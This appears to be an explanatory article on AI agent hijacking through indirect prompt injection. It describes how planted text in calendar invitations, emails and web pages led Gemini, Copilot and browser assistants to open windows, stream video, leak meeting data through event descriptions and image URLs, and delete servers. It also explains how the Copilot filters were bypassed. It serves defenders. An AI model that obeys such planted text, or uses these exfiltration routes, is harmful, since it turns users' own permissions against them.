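# Hijacked AI assistants: how attackers misuse the permissions an assistant holds, and how to limit the damage

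## What agent hijacking is and why permissions set the damage

An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, add an event to a calendar or switch on a boiler. The user gives it permission to use these tools, and ordinary software around the model runs them. Developers call the assistant an agent when it chooses its own steps towards a goal. In agent hijacking, a third party plants instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email, and the assistant acts on them with the user's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need a password or any contact with the user's devices.

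The running example here is an assistant that can read its user's mail, files, contacts and calendar. It can also send mail, create calendar events, invite people to them, and open links. At home it controls the lights, a boiler and the windows. Researchers have turned a similar set of tools against users of Google's Gemini. This morning the user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox and enter a dentist appointment that the practice has confirmed by email.

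### One stream of text

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the loop on which such systems run. For the morning's request it goes like this:

1. The host, meaning the software around the model, assembles one long text: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. From that text the model produces a structured call, which is the name of a tool with its arguments. Here the call is to read the unread messages in the inbox.
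3. The host executes the call with the user's credentials. The mail service finds the credentials valid and returns the messages.
4. The host adds the messages to the text and runs the model again. The model can now produce the call that creates the dentist appointment, and after it the summary.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent by much the same loop, in which software prompts a model, processes its output and feeds the results into the next prompt. The model only produces text, and the host turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a mailbox or a window.

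The trouble starts at step 4, because the text the model uses to produce its next call now includes messages from everyone who has written to the user. A newsletter, a delivery notice and a stranger's email appear in the same text as the user's own request.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping outside content in labels and training models to rank the developer's and the user's words above anything that arrives through a tool. But the labels are more text in the model's input, and the ranking is a learned tendency, so nothing in the model guarantees that it will never treat a sentence from an email as a command.

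In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre traces prompt injection to how a language model works. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without distinguishing instructions from data. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can never run that text. A language model has no such separation. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV and the system approves the candidate.

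He predicts that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. Someone deciding what an assistant may do today needs only the weaker claim that models usually follow the right instructions, but nobody can promise that they always will.

### Injection, hijacking and their neighbours

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, covers attacks that exploit this missing boundary. NIST divides them by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the system's own user enters instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a resource the system will read, and the user is often the victim.

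Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the person attacking the model was the person prompting it. They showed that someone else could attack it, using Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, code-completion engines and applications they had built themselves. A web page open beside Bing's chat sidebar could steer the chat with text that was invisible to the user. They named assistants that read and send mail as targets, and they foresaw a worm that would make each mail assistant pass it on to the next victim. The demonstrations were qualitative and used systems from early 2023, so they show that the attack works but not how often. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run a stranger's code, a comparison that still holds up.

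*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking as a kind of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in data that an agent is likely to take in, causing the agent to do something harmful that it was never meant to do. Hijacking ends in action, so a planted email that leads an assistant to send a file to a stranger is a hijack, while one that only skews the morning's summary is an indirect injection but not a hijack.

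Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain text that the developer trained it to refuse. A hijacker may instead request ordinary actions, such as sending a file or opening a window, where the only problem is who is making the request. A model's record of refusing harmful requests therefore reveals little about how easily outsiders can steer it. The techniques overlap, though, and NIST lists jailbreaks among the methods that attackers can use in an indirect injection.

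A stolen account is a different problem from a hijacked agent, although the mailbox may look much the same afterwards. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes an agent that injected content manipulates into misusing its own authority from a credential that an attacker copies and replays from somewhere else. Alarms for logins from unfamiliar places can catch the replayed credential but not the hijack, because the hijacked agent's calls come from the usual host with the usual credentials. Changing the password also leaves the planted email in place. However, a hijack can lead to a stolen account. One of the tasks CAISI set for hijacked agents was to send a two-factor authentication code to an outsider, and an attacker with that code may be close to getting into the account.

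An assistant can also do harm without an attacker. It may misread the dentist's email and book the wrong day, or delete a message it was supposed to file. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classes such faults as endogenous, meaning that they arise inside the agent, and separates them from attacks by outside adversaries. Tight permissions limit the damage in both cases. But an accident affects whichever tool the assistant is using, while an attacker looks for the most valuable one. A year without a serious mistake is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will fare under attack.

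### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, was in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where it kept the statistics in a file named STAT.

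The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler's licence allowed it to write there. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote to the user's chosen file was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody later added the licence. A special check for the name BILL would not have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and might gain more. He concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to indicate which applied to which file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two authorities,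 but soon found that some of its applications needed more than two.

Such a licence is a case of ambient authority. This is authority that covers whatever a program requests simply because the program holds it, without the program having to single out the permission it means to use. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) applies the term to Hardy's compiler and reduces the story to a definition. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs when:

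- U does not hold (o, r);
- D does hold (o, r);
- U sends D a request;
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

All four conditions are met when the sender of a planted email takes the place of U and the assistant takes the place of D. The assistant has the right to read the user's files and open the windows, but the sender does not. The authority is ambient in Hardy's sense because the host attaches the user's credentials to a call regardless of which sentence in the stream led to it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content gains the human user's authority.

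An assistant differs from Hardy's compiler in ways that affect what a designer can hope to fix. The compiler followed fixed code, and the user could choose only the name of one output file, so the worst result was debugging text overwriting a file in SYSX. An assistant interprets language, so planted text can influence which tool it calls, with what arguments and in what order. Greshake and colleagues suspected that an attacker might need only to state a goal and leave the steps to the model. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data through web requests, likewise finds that the attacker does not need to know the tools' format.

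Hardy's cure also applies only partly to assistants. He proposed the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a capability for the file that is to receive it. A user without a capability for BILL cannot direct the compiler to write there. This works because the compiler's programmers knew which authority they meant for each write and lacked only a way to express it. In an assistant, no line of code records what each call is for. The user did grant the right to send mail and may want it used again tomorrow. According to *Silent Egress*, the ambiguity in older cases was about whom the deputy was serving, whereas now it is about what the user intended. David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk designers can reduce but not remove. This is an argument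 against expecting capabilities to cure hijacking, but they are still useful because even a confused assistant cannot use a token for one calendar to open a window.

Sources also disagree about what "confused deputy" means. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the agent holds a permission that its own authenticated user lacks. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access. Making the agent act with the employee's permissions fixes this. The household assistant already acts with only its user's permissions, so it is not a confused deputy under this definition, but a stranger can still misuse it by sending an email. A vendor's promise that an assistant "can only do what you can do" therefore addresses the salary case but does little to protect the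 user's own mailbox, files and windows.

### The chance of a hijack and the harm it does

If nobody can rule out the confusion, the remaining way to reduce the damage is to limit what a confused assistant can do. This principle is older than Hardy's paper. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this least privilege and recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It was one of eight principles they offered because no one knew how to build a system without flaws.

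The Tymshare case shows that least privilege limits the damage a deputy can do without making it any harder to confuse. The compiler needed to write only one file of its own, STAT, but held a licence for a whole directory. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing records. A user could still have confused the compiler by naming STAT as the output file, and Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too.

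It helps, then, to keep two quantities apart: the chance that a planted instruction takes effect, and the harm that follows if it does. For one attempted hijack, the expected harm is roughly

expected harm = Σ p(a) × h(a)

where the sum runs over every action a that the tools allow, p(a) is the chance that the attempt brings that action about, and h(a) is the harm the action does. (Real harms do not simply add up. Reading private files costs the user nothing until some other tool can carry their contents out.)

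Better training and filters can lower the probability that an attack succeeds, but it is risky to rely on them alone. That probability depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. When red-teamers wrote new attacks for a model from October 2024, CAISI saw the success rate rise from 11% to 81%. Attackers can also try many times, because emails cost little to send. If each planted email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred emails give a 63% chance of at least one hijack.

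Permissions affect the sum in another way. If the host refuses every call to the window controls, p for "open the windows" is zero, whatever the attacker writes and however often. This holds only if software outside the model refuses the calls. A developer instruction to leave the windows alone can't guarantee it, because the model reads that instruction in the same stream of text as the attack.

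The actions still open to an attacker differ enormously in how much harm they do. CAISI's test tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient to emailing out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average success rate across such tasks hides most of what the files' owner would want to know.

The morning's request for a summary and a dentist appointment needs a tool that reads mail, a tool that creates a calendar event, and perhaps one that checks the calendar for clashes. It doesn't need access to files, contacts, outgoing mail, links, lights, the boiler or the windows. If the assistant has all of those tools anyway, then by David C's yardstick, the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. The attacker could read and send the user's mail and operate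 the windows.

Giving the assistant only the tools that the request needs makes the harm far smaller but does not eliminate it. The same planted email is just as likely to confuse the model, and the assistant could still falsify the summary or add a fake appointment. If the calendar tool can also invite guests, the assistant could send the text of a private message in an invitation.

Permissions also have some effect on the chance of a hijack, because each source the assistant may read is a way in. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox needs protection but can also contain hostile instructions. Removing access to mail would block the planted email completely, but it would also make the summary impossible. Because current defences do not offer full protection, NIST suggests that designers may assume injection is possible wherever a model receives untrusted input. If the remaining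 harm is still more than the user or the organisation can bear, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

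## How a hijack gets from a message to a tool

Many commercial assistants divide their work among several agents, each with its own tools. A hijack that starts in one agent can still reach the tools of another, as Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed on Google's Gemini assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. Using instructions planted in meeting invitations, they opened windows, switched on a boiler and streamed video from a phone.

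### An orchestrator and its agents

The study covered Gemini's web and mobile applications and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. According to the researchers, one language model, the orchestrator, interacts with the user. It breaks a request into tasks, hands each task to a specialised agent, and uses the agents' results to answer the user.

The Calendar agent can list, create, change and delete events. Other agents handle Gmail, files in Google Drive, and Google Home, which Gemini uses to control lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances. On Android phones, a Utilities agent can open web addresses and launch installed apps. The set of agents varies by device, and Gemini may have more tools on Android than on an iPhone or the web.

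Gemini also has short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the current conversation, including what the agents have returned, so it corresponds to the single stream of text in the basic loop. Long-term memory includes the notes Gemini keeps for the user, called "Saved Info", and information from the user's files, mail and meetings. Saved notes carry over into later conversations.

### From the invitation to the window

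The attack on the windows went like this:

1. The attacker, who needs to know only the victim's email address, sends a meeting invitation with instructions planted in its title. Google Calendar adds the event to the user's week.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator gives the task to the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and their titles.
3. The Calendar agent returns its list, and the planted title enters the orchestrator's context next to the user's question. Gemini answers the question. Nothing happens in the flat yet.
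4. The user thanks Gemini. The orchestrator runs again on the whole conversation, which still contains the title, and this time it calls the Google Home agent.
5. The Google Home agent opens the windows with the permission that the user granted when setting up the devices.

The user asked for a list of meetings and then said something polite. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to do something, but only something people do several times a day.

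The pause between steps 3 and 4 is deliberate. Some assistants fix their plan before they read outside content and do not revise it afterwards, so planted text cannot add a new action to the task in progress. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains how a delay gets round this. The planted text ties the unwanted action to something the user will say later, and when the user says it, the orchestrator makes a new plan with the text still in its context. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated the technique against Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later, according to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). The delay probably also makes the cause harder for a victim to spot, because the conversation is no longer about the calendar when the windows move.

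The researchers operated the boiler and the lights by the same path. WIRED reports that in a Tel Aviv flat the lights went out, the boiler came on and the smart shutters over four windows rolled up. The paper refers to opened windows and cites burglary as a risk. Raised shutters expose a room to view, but a burglar would still have to get past the glass, so the harm depends on which device the assistant controls.

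### Five classes of threat

Nassi and colleagues sort what they found into five classes, according to what the planted text reaches.

| Class | What the planted text reaches | One outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Google Assistant reads abuse aloud to the user |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Saved notes that later conversations use | Gemini repeats disinformation in later conversations |
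| Tool misuse | Another tool of the agent that read the text | The Calendar agent deletes an event |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | The Google Home agent turns on the boiler |
| Automatic app invocation | An app outside the assistant | Zoom opens and streams video of the user |

Every attack in the study begins with short-term context poisoning, and some stop there. In one test, the assistant claimed that the user had a bad medical result and then insulted them. In another, it recommended investing in a crowdfunding project and linked to it. Neither attack needed any permission beyond reading the calendar. These are injections rather than hijacks, but they show that an assistant that can't take actions can still distress or mislead its user.

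"Short-term" describes the conversation, but the invitation stays in the calendar after the conversation ends and can enter the context again whenever Gemini reads that week's events. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, because the text comes back only if the assistant fetches it. A poisoned note in long-term memory goes into every later conversation without needing to be fetched, and deleting the invitation doesn't remove it. Nassi and colleagues did not run a memory experiment themselves and credit the attack on Gemini's memory to Rehberger.

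The tool-misuse experiment involved only the calendar. After the user asked for the week's events, the Calendar agent deleted one at random. It could do this because it had tools for both reading and deleting events. The researchers also made it add events. A user who notices a missing event can easily restore it, but someone who relies on the assistant for the day's schedule has little reason to check the calendar itself.

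### Why isolating the agents did not help

Google had anticipated the danger of one agent steering another. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent. Each agent also worked in a private context and returned only its output to the orchestrator.

The attack worked without breaking either rule. The Calendar agent's job is to return event titles, and the attacker had planted instructions in a title, so the orchestrator received them as part of a correct answer. The orchestrator, which could launch every agent, then called the Google Home agent. It was the only component allowed to make that call, so a check on the caller's identity would have found nothing wrong.

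The orchestrator was the confused deputy, in Hardy's terms. Google had followed least privilege by giving the Calendar agent narrow authority, but it let the agent's output influence the orchestrator, which had authority over everything. Text from the calendar could therefore lead to actions that the Calendar agent had no authority to take itself.

Isolation forced the attacker to go through the orchestrator and, in the demonstrations that crossed from one agent to another, to wait for a second message from the user. It is not a complete defence, but the paper still recommends it in nearly the form Gemini already had, with agents sharing only their output with the orchestrator. The paper's other proposals address the weak point more directly. One would forbid the orchestrator from launching agents after a tool has brought in outside data.

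### From the assistant to other apps

The Utilities agent let the attack reach apps outside Gemini. On Android, opening a web address can launch the app that handles it. In the demonstration, after a user asked about meetings and thanked Gemini, the phone opened Zoom, joined the attacker's meeting and began to stream video. Zoom's own permissions allowed it to use the camera. A user who reviewed only what Gemini may do would see an agent that opens links and might not think of the camera.

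The attacker could also use the browser to collect data and start downloads. When the Utilities agent opened a page on a server the researchers controlled, the server received the phone's IP address, which gives a rough location, and the phone started to download a file. A web address can also carry data. In one test, Gemini opened an address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, and the server recorded them. In a similar test that began with an email, the address contained the subject line of a message in the user's inbox. The paper calls this exfiltration of emails, though a subject line reveals much less than the body of a message.

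Security specialists call this kind of spread lateral movement. Brodt and colleagues classify it by the boundary the attack crosses. The attack can spread between agents within one application, between applications on one device, or to other devices and other people's assistants. The Gemini study demonstrated movement between agents and between applications on a phone.

Assistants other than Google's have allowed this too. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They found lateral movement in none of the three from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 onward. They picked prominent cases, so the counts are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. In one case of lateral movement, a ticket in the task tracker Jira led the coding assistant Cursor to leak credentials. In another, a comment thread on the code-hosting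 site GitHub led Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to leak data from Gmail.

For the household assistant, this changes what its user has to count before letting it read invitations. If isolation had worked, a planted invitation could have reached only the calendar's own tools:

reach of an invitation = calendar actions

With an orchestrator that reads every agent's output and can launch every agent, the reach becomes

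reach of an invitation = calendar + mail + files + home + utilities + apps that a link can open

where each term stands for the actions available there. This is an upper limit. The researchers did not try every combination, and they did not show every outcome on one product: they deleted the calendar event in the web version and operated the home devices through the mobile app. The total is still the sensible figure to plan with, because someone granting a permission cannot know which combinations an attacker will get to work.

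### What had to be true for the attack to work

The researchers attacked only their own Gemini accounts, phones and appliances. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, told WIRED that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare". Because the experiments ran on the live product, they are stronger evidence than tests on a mock-up. However, the paper does not report how many attempts each one took, and its risk scores are based on judgments of what an attacker needs and what a victim loses, rather than on a count of successful attacks.

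App invocation worked only on Android because it relies on how Android lets one app launch another. The Zoom attack in this form did not affect Gemini users on iPhones or the web.

The invitation first had to get into the calendar. Google Calendar has a setting to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default. They answered that they had shown some of the attacks with planted text in an email's subject or a document's title. The attack therefore does not depend on the calendar, but their answer leaves open whether they changed the setting. The paper also assumes that most people leave the default alone, which helps its case only if the default let the attacker's invitation in.

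The default has since become stricter, or at least Google now applies the stricter default widely. When *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced Google's known-sender option, users had to choose it themselves. Guidance from Brown University now describes it as a new default and warns staff and students against switching back. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says that Google Calendar by default adds events automatically only if the user has interacted with the sender before. The default on the researchers' accounts in early 2025 is still disputed.

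Even the strict setting does not block every attacker. Google treats senders as known if they are in the user's contacts, share the user's company domain, or have interacted with the user before. Several of the attackers that Nassi and colleagues imagine would meet that test, such as a spouse or boss who wants to know where the user is, or a former friend who wants to get into the flat. A stranger's invitation still arrives by email, and an assistant that summarises the inbox could read the planted text there. The researchers triggered the Zoom stream from an email as well as from an invitation, so tightening the calendar setting alone would not have stopped it.

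### The worm

The last of the 14 threats that Nassi and colleagues list is a computer worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. They rate its risk as critical, but they describe it as something attackers could build on the email attack. The planted text would extract email contacts along with the user's data and send them to the attacker's server, which would then send the same planted text to those contacts.

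The paper doesn't describe such a run. Nassi, Cohen and Yair's project page does not list the worm among the outcomes they triggered. The email test leaked a subject line, so a worm would still have had to harvest contacts and infect a second user. Brodt and colleagues attribute self-replication to a different worm, Morris II, from March 2024, in which mail assistants copied the planted text into the emails they sent. The proposed Gemini worm would instead rely on the attacker's server to send each new round.

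Phishing and disinformation are also less firmly established than the paper's count of 14 threats suggests. The case for phishing is that an attacker could replace the crowdfunding link with a link to a fake login page, and the evidence for disinformation comes from Rehberger's earlier work. The paper reports videos of all 14 threats, but its text describes experiments for eleven. Those eleven include the windows, the boiler and the Zoom stream, so the finding that a hijack can move between agents and apps does not depend on the other three.

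### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings to Google through its bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and the two sides met by video on 6 March. In June Google published an account of its defences, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), and it also gave the researchers a statement for their paper. Each defence acts at a different point on the path from message to tool.

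Some defenses act on the text or on the model that reads it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks. It also built classifiers, separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out before Gemini answers. Google was still rolling out the classifiers in June. It also surrounds outside content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. These measures can make a planted title less likely to steer the orchestrator, but none is certain to work.

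Other defences limit what the assistant does next. Gemini does not display images from external addresses, and it removes links from its answers if Google's Safe Browsing service flags them as suspicious. Both measures are meant to stop data from leaving in a web address. Gemini may also ask the user to confirm some risky operations, such as deleting an event. Google says in its full statement in the paper that it extended confirmations to potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, actions that cross from one application to another, and the control of devices. This covers the attack in which a user's thank-you triggers the opening of a window. Like any block on a tool, confirmation works only if the host enforces it, and the user can still approve the call by mistake.

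When a defence stops an attack, Gemini tells the user and links to an explanation. This doesn't help when the defences miss an attack. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users about every operation the assistant has carried out and giving them a button to reverse it.

Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, and that the results confirmed the defences were robust. Google's statement includes no success rates. Google also calls the researchers' techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product. The researchers say the five layers were either ineffective or not yet in place during their study, so their results do not show how the hardened Gemini would perform. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that Google had to patch another attack route, through phone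 notifications, later in 2025.

By April 2026 Google had combined several of these controls. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a central policy engine that governs confirmations, link cleaning, and rules about which tools may follow one another. When a new attack appears, staff can change these rules by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools and outside researchers, generates variants of them, and tests its defences against the enlarged set.

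Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who later worked with Nassi on the kill-chain paper, was more pessimistic. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), he praised the Gemini study and argued that nobody can block such attacks as a class without new fundamental science of language models. Wen was more hopeful, telling WIRED that layered defences might reach a point where ordinary users need not worry much. Gavish reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but he gives no figure, so customers cannot tell from his account how many still succeed.

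## Listing what each permission exposes and rating the harm

The damage a successful hijack would do depends on what the assistant's tools can read, change and reach, so the first step is to list these for each tool. This doesn't require knowing how likely a hijack is.

### Four questions about each tool

An inventory starts by splitting each product into the functions the assistant can call. "Calendar" on a settings page may stand for reading events, creating them, deleting them and inviting guests, and these functions do very different harm. For each one, the person making the inventory records:

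1. What it reads. This means the private data it exposes, and also who else can write in the same place, because those people can plant instructions there.
2. What it changes. Sharing settings and saved notes count here as well as messages and files.
3. Whom it can reach. This includes everyone who can see the result and whoever runs any server that the tool contacts.
4. Whether the user can undo the effect. A user can restore a deleted event but can't recall an email that someone has read.

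Whether outsiders can write what a tool reads matters even if the tool exposes nothing private. Nassi and colleagues warn that an attacker could put instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and wait for people nearby to ask Gemini where to eat. They also warn about assistants that summarise notifications as they arrive, as Apple Intelligence does, because the attacker would not have to wait for a user's request. They did not demonstrate either attack in that study.

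The table applies the four questions to the household assistant's tools and to three permissions it lacks but many assistants have: notifications, memory and a browser where the user is logged in. The entries are typical, but a particular product may allow less.

| Permission | Reads | Changes | Can reach | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Messages, including login codes; anyone can write to the inbox | Sends, files and deletes messages | Any email address | Deleted mail usually; sent mail no |
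| Calendar | Events, including text from whoever sent an invitation | Adds, edits and deletes events; invites guests | Guests and anyone who can see the calendar | The event yes; what others have read in it no |
| Files | Documents and comments, including other people's | Edits, deletes and shares files | Everyone with access to the file | Often, if the service keeps old versions |
| Links | The page that opens | May start a download or launch an app | The server, which receives the address and any data in it | No |
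| Notifications | Previews of messages from many apps | May send replies | The people who wrote the messages | Sent replies no |
| Memory | Saved notes about the user | Adds and alters notes | Nobody directly, but notes affect later conversations | Yes, if the user finds the note |
| Logged-in browser | Every account with an open session, and sometimes local files | Most things the user could do on those sites | Anyone those accounts can contact | Depends on the site |
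| Home devices | The state of lights, boiler and windows | Switches or opens them | People near the home | The setting yes; a burglary no |

The "can reach" column is the easiest to get wrong, because several tools that don't appear to send anything can still pass data to an outsider.

### A calendar entry that leaked private meetings

In January 2026 The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported a flaw in Gemini that Miggo Security had found. The attack used a calendar event to carry data out:

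1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions hidden in the event's description.
2. The user asks Gemini a routine question, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday.
3. Gemini reads the invitation, summarises all the user's meetings for a particular day, creates a new event and writes the summary in its description.
4. Gemini gives the user a harmless answer, and the attacker reads the new event.

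Whether the last step works depends on the calendar's settings. According to Miggo, the attacker could see the new event in many company configurations. Dataconomy (2026) reports that the event's participants could read the updated description. If nobody else can see the calendar, the attacker could read the summary only if the assistant also invited them to the event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

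Permission to create calendar events can expose data, because an event holds text that other people can read. A settings page would describe the permission as creating events, so a user might reasonably assume that at worst it could clutter their week. In a different case, an assistant revealed its developer's instructions by writing them into a form. Praetorian, another security company, concluded from that case, as quoted in The Hacker News, that data could leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to.

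An inventory should list who can read each item the assistant can write to. For a calendar, that means checking who shares it and whether the assistant can invite guests. A shared folder or a family shopping list needs the same check.

### A leak without a sending tool

Data can also leave through a part of the product that nobody lists as a tool. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's mail and documents to answer questions, could not send email on its own. But in January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found a way to get internal data out of it and called the flaw EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

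The attacker emailed an employee a message that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the message along with internal material. The instructions made Copilot add an image to its answer, with sensitive details from that material in the image's web address. The chat window then fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

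Microsoft had three defences on this path. A classifier checked incoming text for planted instructions but missed a message phrased as a request to a human reader. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise the kind of link the attack used. The chat window could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given, so the request went to Teams and from there to the attacker.

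The Teams service shows why the "can reach" column has to list a request's final destination. An administrator who looked at the approved list would have seen Microsoft's own domains and wrongly concluded that no data could leave.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a zero-click attack. The employee had to ask Copilot something, but did not have to open the email or click on a link. Reddy and Gujral also call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. But this was a working demonstration by Aim Labs, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure.

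EchoLeak shows that the chat window belongs in the household assistant's inventory. If the window loads images from any address, any answer the assistant writes can leak data, even if the user has switched off outgoing mail, invitations and links.

### Browsers that are already logged in

Browser access is the hardest permission to describe because it includes every account the user is logged in to. It may also include access to parts of the computer. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, notes that Chrome lets its built-in Gemini panel read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone.

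Zenity, a security company, tested browser assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity and presented the results in August 2026. It found more than 20 security issues, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. In one test, Zenity asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to sign up for a newsletter. Instructions hidden on the sign-up page led Atlas to open the user's WhatsApp session and message every contact, asking them to sign up as well, so the attack could spread. Because the user was already logged in, the attack did not need a flaw in WhatsApp itself.

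SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* lists more of Zenity's results. Gemini in Chrome deleted servers the user rented from Amazon. Atlas made a user's private code repositories public. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension sent phishing emails, and it could get past two-factor authentication by waiting for the one-time code to arrive in the user's email. Perplexity's Comet stole the contents of a password manager and changed its master password.

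Someone who thought of the permission as "browsing" would have predicted few of these outcomes. The outcomes show what is possible, but neither outlet gives success rates, and the results don't support a ranking of products. SC Media thought Chrome with Gemini did best, while Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas the best protected. Google patched everything Zenity reported to it. The other companies said they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before, or did not think them worth fixing.

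In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading the user's data on another. An assistant that reads one site and types into another can carry the data across. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested existing products in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* and found that they frequently broke the policy, both under attack and in ordinary use.

Even a strict separation of sites would not prevent every leak. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a different defence for browser assistants, describes a test in which a planted message on a social network instructs the assistant to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address never leaves the site, but anyone can read it there. Copying the dentist's address from an email into a map site, by contrast, moves data between sites but does little harm. The inventory therefore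 needs to record who can see each place where the assistant can type, which a list of permitted sites doesn't show.

Other software in the browser may be able to operate the assistant too. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found such a weakness in Claude for Chrome. Another extension with access to Anthropic's website could fake a click that started one of nine preset tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, their latest Google document with its comments, and their calendar. The attacker could not write their own tasks, because Anthropic had restricted outside callers to the fixed list after an earlier flaw.

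The attacker here is a program on the user's computer rather than the author of an email or a web page, so this is not indirect prompt injection in the sense used so far, although Manifold classifies it that way. Manifold's report describes how the task starts, but not how the attacker would collect what Claude reads. Still, the case shows that the inventory should include each permission's settings. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 on a standard ten-point severity scale under the default setting, which requires the user to approve the task, and 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking".

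The Hacker News unpacked the extension and confirmed that the weakness was still there. Manifold had reported it in May, and Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July. The problem affects more than one vendor. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome.

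Two days before Anthropic announced its extension in August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he strongly expected the idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, 2025). Later findings fit his prediction but don't prove it, because vendors have fixed many of the individual flaws.

### Why combinations matter

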